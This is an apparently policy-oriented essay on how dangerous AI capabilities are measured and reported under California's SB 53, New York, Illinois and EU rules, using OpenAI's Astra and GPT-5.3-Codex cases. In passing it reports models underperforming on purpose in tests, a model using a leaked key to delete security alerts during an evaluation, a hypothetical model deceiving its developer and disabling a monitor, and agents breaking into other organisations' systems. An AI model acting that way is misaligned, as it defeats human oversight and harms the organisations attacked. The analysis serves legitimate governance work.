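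The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when testers can recognise a good answer but nobody can supply one. It recovered most of the coding ability but did badly on mathematics, because the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution that there was almost nothing to reward. This matters for legal thresholds because the most reliable method, training on good examples, is unavailable for some of the most dangerous abilities, those beyond the reach of human experts. Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover than these artificial ones. In a small experiment, models that had learned the password from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it later.

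A model may also deliberately underperform during testing, so its score can fall well short of what it can do.

The password experiments left out gains from tools, scaffolding and longer computation. In 2026, those sources produced the largest measured gaps.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays through a harness, the scaffolding that connects it to the test. In September 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, published two results on the same day for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

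The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The model is given everything it needs to solve each game, but it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

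These best scores came from different settings for how long the model reasons. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the gap is almost the same, at 62.7% against 98.6%. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, because a model that retains its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. A tester who assumes that a bigger budget always reveals more ability could therefore spend more and get a lower score.

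OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its explanation.

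OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so customers were using a more capable system than the one the benchmark had measured. An authority that relied on the official score would have underestimated a product already on sale, even though no one had invented a new technique.

Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread through the press, including TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was a large advance on either measure, but part of the reported gap came from the harness rather than the model.

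### Cyber scores and the computation allowed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar effect in tests of hacking, which, unlike puzzle games, can cause harm. An AI agent reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and testers usually stop it after a fixed number. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular let models use many more tokens than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a way to condense their earlier work.

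Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models, which tended to get stuck. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which a criminal could easily afford. Evaluators pay much more because they have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable estimate.

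AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate using two million tokens might reach 30% using 50 million. These figures were illustrative, and AISI acknowledged that its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates. It also could not fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's.

Later in 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields. Raising the allowance from one million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual allowance. AISI's explanation is that longer computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it fails. An agent can readily do this when hacking but mostly can't when developing a biological weapon, since it can't discover from text alone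 whether a culture has grown. The cyber results may therefore provide little evidence about biological risk.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI tested models on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for a catastrophic-risk threshold.

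AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is less certain because the longest task in the cyber suite that AISI had described earlier takes 12 hours. The difference could still decide whether a duty applies. If a company put the dangerous level at ten hours and set its alarm at five, the model would be well below the alarm when tested with 2.5 million tokens but already past the dangerous level with 50 million.

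The token allowance also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a measure of capability doubled every four months, a 60% steeper trend would have it double every two and a half months. A regulator who relied on the growth rate from tests with the smaller allowance would therefore allow too much time for a response.

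AISI recommends that evaluators publish a curve showing how the score changes with the amount of computation allowed. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, readers know the result understates the model's capability. California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe a harness or a token allowance, so two companies could honestly report different results for equally capable models.

### Which ability a threshold should count

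Some techniques bring out an ability a model already had, while others add something it lacked. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses are fairly clearly the first kind. Neither gave Astra any hints about the games, and the better one mainly let it remember its own thoughts. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and other small tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

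Separating a model's skill from that of the software around it makes sense when comparing the model with humans, but a legal threshold for danger should usually count the combined performance of model and software. Someone attacking a power company will use whatever programs are available, and the damage will be the same whether the decisive skill was in the model or in the software.

Counting everything the system can do would credit the model with what the scaffolding contributes. If the scaffolding contains a finished attack program, almost any model could launch it, so launching it should not put a frontier model over a threshold. Testers can check for this by running the same scaffolding with an older model. If the older model does nearly as well, the danger comes mainly from the scaffolding, but if it fails, the new model is making the difference. SB 53 has a similar limit, since its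 definition of catastrophic risk, as Goodwin notes, excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Developers could object that they can't foresee every tool that someone might attach to a model, and a threshold that counted all possible future tools would be impossible to test. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company tries to test models with appropriate scaffolding and computation to assess the systems that people are likely to build with them. This seems the best standard for a law as well, although people can disagree about what is likely.

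### How developers set safety buffers

How large a safety buffer needs to be depends on how much the model might improve before the next test and how much ability the last test missed.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes measuring the margin in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The developer then looks for a set of test results expected of a model at that distance from the threshold. Another approach is to make the test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and treated the threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

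Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The survey by Davidson and colleagues suggests why the second condition was needed. Several enhancements each improved performance more than a sixfold increase in training compute would, so a model could improve as much as the first condition allowed between tests without another large training run.

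The 2026 version has "alert thresholds", designed to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress suggests that the buffer has become too small, Google may test more often or change the alert threshold, but it is not required to do either. Google may also change the threshold after a model has reached it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level. That may be reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google changed it for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

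An elicitation gap uses up some or all of the buffer before any delay begins. Under the formula given earlier, a fourfold buffer allows a lag of 178 days if capability doubles every 89 days. If the test understated the model's ability by a factor of three, the remaining buffer allows only 37 days. If it understated the ability by a factor of seven, the difference between AISI's two cyber estimates, the model had already passed the dangerous level before the testers finished.

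Developers could make buffers very large, but they would then have to restrict many harmless models. They could also put more effort into testing. The DeepMind paper considers a rule that testers should put in more effort than any likely attacker, and rejects it as probably too cautious and a poor use of researchers' time. It concludes that the right amount of elicitation remains an open question. Google's framework acknowledges that outsiders may put significantly more effort into bringing out dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

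AISI's work suggests that evaluators can partly address this by raising the computation limit until the score stops improving. However, a score that levels off in a poor harness can rise again in a better one. Testing also becomes more expensive as models learn to use more computation, and AISI is still looking for ways to predict the results of long runs from short ones. Past gaps are a poor guide to how large the buffer should be, because newer models have gained more from extra computation than older ones did.

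### A threshold passed after release

Suppose a company's safety framework sets a cyber threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours, with an alarm at 10 hours. The company finishes training a model on 1 March. In tests later that month, the model manages 8-hour tasks, which is below the alarm, so the company releases it on 1 April with ordinary safeguards. On 1 July, an outside programmer publishes a scaffold that divides a long attack into parts, keeps better records and retries failed steps. With it, the same model manages 24-hour tasks, which is above the threshold. The company repeats the experiment and confirms the result on 29 July.

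If the scaffold used only familiar techniques, a competent tester could have built it in March, so the ability emerged on 1 March and the lag until the company's conclusion was 150 days. If the scaffold depended on a new idea, the ability is more accurately dated to that idea, perhaps shortly before 1 July, and the lag was about a month. Either way, the alarm was set too high. The scaffold tripled the model's performance, so the alarm had to be at a third of the threshold or lower to allow for the gain.

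According to Mayer Brown (2025), California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The company published its report on 1 April and has not modified the model since. A stranger's scaffold is not a new version released by the company, so the discovery probably requires no second transparency report.

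The answer is less clear if the company adds the scaffold to its own product. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The company could argue that the model is the trained network, which hasn't changed. A regulator could reply that the report exists to tell the public about risk, and that the risk has tripled by the company's own measure. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the law better, but the company's reading fits the words "version of an existing frontier model" at least as well. Fine-tuning would fit the clause more easily because it changes the network itself, though a small amount might not count as substantial.

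The discovery probably isn't a critical safety incident either, because nobody has been harmed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators added the requirement of actual harm to some categories when they amended the bill. In this example, the company may have no duty to tell the state about an advanced capability that is already public, even though the legislature's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, describe reporting as a way for the government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge".

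The company must still follow its own framework. If the framework requires new tests whenever credible evidence suggests that a model has passed a threshold, the company has to test the model and apply the prescribed safeguards. If it requires tests only before a release, the company may have no duty to test until its next release. Google's framework provides for another full assessment of a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities that Google believes could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable, but an outsider's scaffold does not create a later version. Google also promises to learn from monitoring after release, which might well lead it to act, but the framework does not specify when monitoring must lead to a new assessment.

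The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's, so the answer would probably be the same once their duties apply. The proposed federal act would go further by letting officials demand the model's weights and try the scaffold themselves.

The European rules fit the case better, because they already call for a reassessment when a model's capabilities change materially. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to update their Model Reports when they have reason to believe that the argument for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The company argued that the model was well below the threshold, and results with the new scaffold show otherwise. It should make no difference that an outsider wrote the software. The company still decides whether the change is material, but after confirming a result of 120% it would find it difficult to claim that the change was immaterial.

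American legislators could close the gap by requiring developers to reassess a released model within a fixed period after learning of a credible method that takes it past its threshold. The rule would need a standard for credibility, or anyone could force a company into expensive tests by posting an exaggerated claim. It also would not cover methods that criminals discover and keep secret.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

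If the company in the example runs the model on its own computers, it can still act on 29 July. It can block requests that resemble the scaffold's, limit how long the model works on a task, allow only known customers to use the model, or withdraw it. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer that monitors use in this way may need a smaller safety buffer, because it can interrupt a dangerous enhancement after release.

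None of this works if the company has published the weights. Anyone who downloaded them can run the model on private hardware and share it, even if the company deletes the original. The company can't see how people use these copies, so it learns about a dangerous scaffold only if someone tells it or publishes the method. It also can't rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because fine-tuning easily removes such safeguards, as the DeepMind paper notes. A legal duty could still take effect on 29 July, but the company would have no effective way to act on it. Other people would have to respond, for instance by repairing the software that the model can attack.

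The state laws may also leave nobody responsible for the improved model, because the original developer has released nothing new and the person who improved it probably falls below the compute threshold for a frontier developer. If the original model only just exceeds the threshold, fine-tuning it with 1% of the original compute takes about 10^24 operations, and adding a scaffold requires no training compute.

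Developers who publish weights therefore need a buffer that covers every improvement anyone will make for as long as the model is useful, whereas a company that keeps a model on its own servers only needs to cover improvements until its next test, when it can reconsider. Davidson and colleagues could not say how large the total improvement might be or whether it has a limit.

Publishing weights lets many more people study the model, so they may discover a dangerous ability sooner than the developer would have. Publication also adds less danger once other models with similar abilities and few safeguards are available, and Google's framework allows for this in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. But this reasoning can become circular if each company cites the last release to justify its own, and it doesn't apply to the first model to cross a threshold.

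The most thorough tests should therefore come before a model's weights are published, and should use a version without safeguards, the best available scaffolding and a large amount of computation. A company could also offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders have time to find better ways of using it while the company can still withdraw it.

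## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

Even when a test is thorough, its score does not trigger a legal duty by itself. Someone at the company has to decide whether the score means the model has crossed a threshold, and under California's SB 53 the company also writes that threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows how such a decision works. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No test measures this directly. OpenAI therefore studied past attacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently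 enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a benchmark and set a "canary threshold" for each benchmark.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three benchmarks. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of professional hacking puzzles. But it scored 90% on a benchmark of flaws in web applications, up from 87%, and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attack scenarios, up from eight. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. It still treated the model as High because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level.

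Another developer could have read the same evidence differently. The security company Irregular also tested the model and found that it succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the harder exercises, which required planning and carrying out an attack in several stages under realistic constraints.

### How the scoring rule affects the result

OpenAI counted a simulated attack as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 56% chance of passing under this rule, but would almost never pass if it had to succeed in half of the attempts. The lenient rule is appropriate for assessing an attacker who can keep trying, and the strict one for an attacker who has to succeed before anyone notices.

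Testers also have to decide whether to count solutions they did not intend. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the model had to get past a network's detection software. It set off too many alerts, found a key that someone had left in a log, used it to delete the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI closed the loophole, the model failed on later attempts, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. If OpenAI had counted the first solution, the model would have passed 13 scenarios. A real intruder would use such a key, so there is a good case for counting the solution when testing for a danger threshold.

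For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR obtained a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. If a framework set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would be below it on the first reading and above it on the other two. The lowest and middle readings differ by a factor of 6.3, or about 2.7 doublings, which is almost eight months of progress if capability doubles every 89 days. The two higher readings exceed the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure, so neither is a sound estimate. A company could still choose the scoring rule after seeing the results, unless its framework had fixed the rule beforehand.

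### The legal weight of a company's framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework and bars it from making misleading statements about whether it is doing so, which makes the framework something close to a private regulation. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to the bill merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk" and replaced required safety protocols with the frameworks. As a result, the statute defines the catastrophe to be avoided and lets each developer decide which capabilities would bring it close.

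This arrangement gives companies a reason to be vague, because a company that promises a particular safeguard at a particular score can be caught breaking its promise. Promising "appropriate" measures commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision.

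The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also assessed only what companies had written down, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires. But the wording is what matters when a law enforces the written document. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines when a developer violates its own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

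*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California's SB 53 offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

A company may also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish material changes within 30 days, according to Kwon and Casper, so a company might raise a threshold just before a model reached it and tell the public a month later. A court would presumably judge an earlier violation by the version in force at the time, but a change made before the model reached the threshold could prevent the duty from arising.

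OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. There are good reasons to update a document that old, and OpenAI announced stricter measures along with the rewrite. But a company learns most about a threshold's weaknesses as its models approach it, which is also when it has the most to gain from moving it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell this from sensible revision unless companies explain each change.

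### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this part of SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyber capability but released it without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for at that level. Those safeguards were meant to guard against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

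OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The model had not demonstrated such autonomy, according to proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had set out this interpretation in the system card it published with the model.

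The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reply is hard to assess because the company admits that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. In the system card's discussion of the simulated attacks, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". This adds to the doubt about OpenAI's defence but does not contradict it, because an improvement need not reach the level that calls for safeguards.

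OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyber capability differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It applied safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule out the High level, but withheld them for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated the ability. If it had used the cyber standard for autonomy too, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards, since proxy tests can rarely rule an ability out. Neither standard is unreasonable, but a framework that does not specify which one applies lets the company choose after seeing the results.

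After the allegation, the public had two incompatible readings of the same document. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public could not tell whether an official was deciding between them.

### Precaution and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acted on GPT-6 Astra before it was sure the model had crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and did not classify Astra as Critical.

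Alongside the announcement, OpenAI nevertheless paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting to be transparent about a "potential shift in capabilities".

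By 18 August, OpenAI had also imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning intended for deployment and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. Many research projects involving Astra or cyber capabilities remained paused until they could meet the new standard. These steps are hard to attribute to Astra alone, because in July other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the changes as part of a wider tightening.

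OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, after more evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that a suitably equipped Astra could, without human direction, discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks "across many well-protected systems". Even this definition leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well protected they must be.

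The classification called for stronger safeguards but did not stop the release. OpenAI had already concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that the company would offer Astra widely but limit its most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers. Release began on 3 September, two days after outsiders learned of the classification. They would see most of the evidence only at launch, when OpenAI had promised to publish fuller details of its tests in a system card.

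OpenAI later released a more specialised model at the same level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a system built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. In practice, then, OpenAI treats a Critical rating as requiring it to justify its safeguards, not to withhold the model.

The precaution brought some safeguards forward by 25 days, the time between the first statement and the confirmation. If capability doubles every 89 days, it grows by a modest factor of about 1.2 in that time, though the company was still working out how to contain the model. The full lag was longer than 25 days, because the preliminary tests took place before 7 August and Astra must have had the ability before anyone tested it.

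OpenAI also responded differently when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. In February, it could not rule out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it treated the model as High and activated the safeguards for that level. In August, it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened controls without making the classification. If a framework ties a duty to the classification, the first approach activates the duty as soon as there is serious doubt, while the second lets the company act voluntarily and accept the duty later.

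### Definitions that take time to meet

Even a willing company cannot confirm some thresholds promptly. For example, one of Anthropic's markers for how much AI is accelerating AI development is a sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. Nobody can know that a speed-up is sustained until it has lasted for some time.

Suppose a company requires the faster pace to last six months, and its research doubles in speed on 1 January. It can confirm this on 1 July at the earliest, and by then it has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. If a measure of capability used to double every four months and now doubles every two, it grows almost eightfold during those six months, compared with 2.8-fold at the old pace. A fourfold safety buffer would run out in early May. This calculation assumes that faster research translates directly into more capable models, which may be too pessimistic.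 Still, a company makes more progress during the wait when its research speeds up, which is the case the marker is meant to detect.

The company also has to show that AI caused the change. Over the same six months it may have hired more researchers and bought more computing power, so it needs an estimate of how fast it would have moved without AI. It could have some teams work without AI for comparison, but this would be expensive and unpopular. Asking employees is easier but less reliable. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, double the figure required for the company as a whole, but the company may speed up much less than that. A researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

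Developers have a sensible reason to require that a speed-up last. Progress often jumps when a new model arrives or an experiment happens to work, and a company that tightened its security after every good month would soon stop taking the warning seriously. A framework could keep the long test for a final classification and apply temporary safeguards when the faster pace first appears, as OpenAI did with Astra. These safeguards would lapse if the pace fell back.

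### Gradual change

A system can also cross a threshold through a series of changes, none of them large enough to prompt a decision. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses an internal system in January and then retrains it daily. That system could cross a threshold this way if the developer judges each change immaterial.

SB 53 lets the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The company's framework must describe what triggers an update and how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The EU's Code of Practice gives more guidance, mentioning that additional tools and more computation at the time of use can call for an updated report. But Kwon and Casper point out that a provider may still consider each change in isolation and conclude that none materially undermines its earlier safety argument.

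The version a company uses as its baseline matters more than the size of the threshold. Suppose a system improves by 1% a day and the company considers a 10% improvement material. If it compares each version with the previous day's, it will never find a material change, even though the system is 82% better after 60 days. If it compares each version with the one it last assessed, it will find a material change on the tenth day. A legislature could require companies to use the last assessed version as the baseline without deciding what counts as material.

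The rule would work less neatly in a real company. A test accurate only to within 10% could trigger the rule several days early or late, and somebody would have to run it often enough. Useful improvements also don't arrive in equal daily steps. Still, comparing a system with the last version that anyone properly assessed would stop a company from reaching a new level of capability through a series of changes it considered too small to mention.

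### Expertise and the incentive to wait

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know more than anyone else about their models. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues defends SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. A fixed score in a statute would also soon become outdated. OpenAI has repeatedly replaced or extended its cyber tests as models mastered the old ones, and a legislature could hardly keep up.

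Judgement can also prevent false alarms, which burden both users and developers. After rating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model and made frequent users of certain functions verify their identity. Many of these users are security researchers trying to repair software. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 added about 20% to its computing costs. If every ambiguous benchmark result triggered measures like these, companies would have a strong reason to run fewer tests.

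A developer pays for safeguards itself, but much of the harm from going without them would fall on other people. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and H the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing. Acting is worthwhile for society when p is greater than C/H. If the developer would bear only a fraction f of the harm, acting is worthwhile for the developer when p is greater than C/(fH). If the safeguards cost $5 million and the expected harm is $100 million, acting is worthwhile for society once the probability exceeds 5%, but a developer that would bear a tenth of the harm has a financial reason to wait until the probability reaches 50%.

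This can cause delay even when everyone acts in good faith. The company can order another round of tests, ask for a second opinion or wait for a better benchmark, and each step may be scientifically reasonable. Fear of lawsuits, concern for its reputation and the consciences of its staff give it reasons to act sooner. OpenAI paused profitable work on Astra before it was certain, which shows that these pressures can be strong. However, the pause came within weeks of an embarrassing breach, when the company had unusual reasons to appear careful.

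It also matters who makes the decision inside the company, which outsiders can find hard to establish. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the Astra assessment, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Among the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Outside evaluators could offset some of the incentive to wait, but they also need a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

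Without writing any thresholds itself, a legislature could require a company to apply the safeguards for a capability level once the company's own tests no longer rule that level out, and to keep them in place until the tests do. The company would still control the tests and thresholds, but it would gain nothing by prolonging the testing because the safeguards would already be in force. The rule would probably cause more false alarms, and a company could try to avoid it by choosing tests whose results would always be easy to interpret as harmless. The rule would also need an exception for safeguards that do not exist yet, because the company's only immediate substitute for them would be to stop using the model.

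## Reporting deadlines and the time authorities need to act

After a developer concludes that something serious has happened, it still has to tell an authority. The state laws set deadlines only for reporting critical safety incidents, not for reporting a test score above a threshold. The European Union also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and a separate one for notifying the European Commission of a model that may pose systemic risk.

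| Legal source | Starting event | Window | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 22757.13(c)(1) | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, section 22757.13(c)(2) | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police, a public safety agency or another appropriate authority |
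| New York's RAISE Act | Developer concludes, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Critical safety incident | No longer than California's | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
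| EU AI Act, Article 52(1) | Model meets the condition for systemic risk, or it becomes known that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developer becomes aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | European AI Office |
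| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Other serious incidents | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | European AI Office |

California's reporting deadlines come from the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, and New York's 72-hour deadline comes from Kwon and Casper's comparison. The New York and Illinois duties had not yet taken effect, so California's were the only state deadlines in force during 2026. The two-week notice appears in *Article 52*, the European Commission's official online text of that article.

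Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one for high-risk systems in Article 73. Article 55 gives no number of days, so the Code of Practice sets the deadlines, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises as 2 to 15 days. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, and five days for cybersecurity breaches, according to the law firm BCLP. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives developers some freedom to decide whether any deadline applies.

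### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery limits how long a developer can wait to report an incident it knows about, but not how long it takes to discover one. Suppose a model deceives its developer on 1 March and disables a monitor, in circumstances that make this a critical safety incident, and nobody examines the logs until 1 June. If the company reports to California 15 days later, on 16 June, it has met its deadline, but 107 days have passed since the incident. A measure of capability that doubles every 89 days grows by a factor of 2.3 in that time. A 72-hour deadline would bring the report forward to 4 June, by which time the measure would still have grown by a factor of 2.1.

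Developers sometimes find incidents late. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If nobody had noticed those cases earlier, a reporting deadline counted from discovery could not have started to run before the review. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

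SB 53 does not specify how much a developer must know before it has "discovered" an incident. An engineer may see a strange log entry on Monday, a security team may confirm a break-in on Friday, and lawyers may take another month to decide whether it meets the statutory definition. The report must explain why the event qualifies, so a company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it can give that explanation. California could answer that a company discovers an incident when it knows the facts, whatever its lawyers have concluded. New York's wording supports the earlier date because a reasonable belief is enough. The Code's two-day deadline likewise applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption.

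A discovery rule also gives a careless company more time than a careful one, since a company that rarely reads its logs finds incidents later and has less to report. Counting the days from the incident would not solve this, because nobody can report an event they don't know about. A legislature could instead require developers to search for incidents. If a company had to review its agents' logs every 30 days, and the review found every incident, California would hear about each one within 45 days of its happening. The Code comes closest to such a duty. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems to them. None of this would reveal an incident inside the developer's own network that nobody outside had noticed.

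### What California can do with a report

A Californian incident report can be very short. The developer gives the date, a plain statement of what happened, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the developer learns more later, it may file an amended report but does not have to. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the secure portal through which the office accepts these reports and the periodic summaries of internal risk. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

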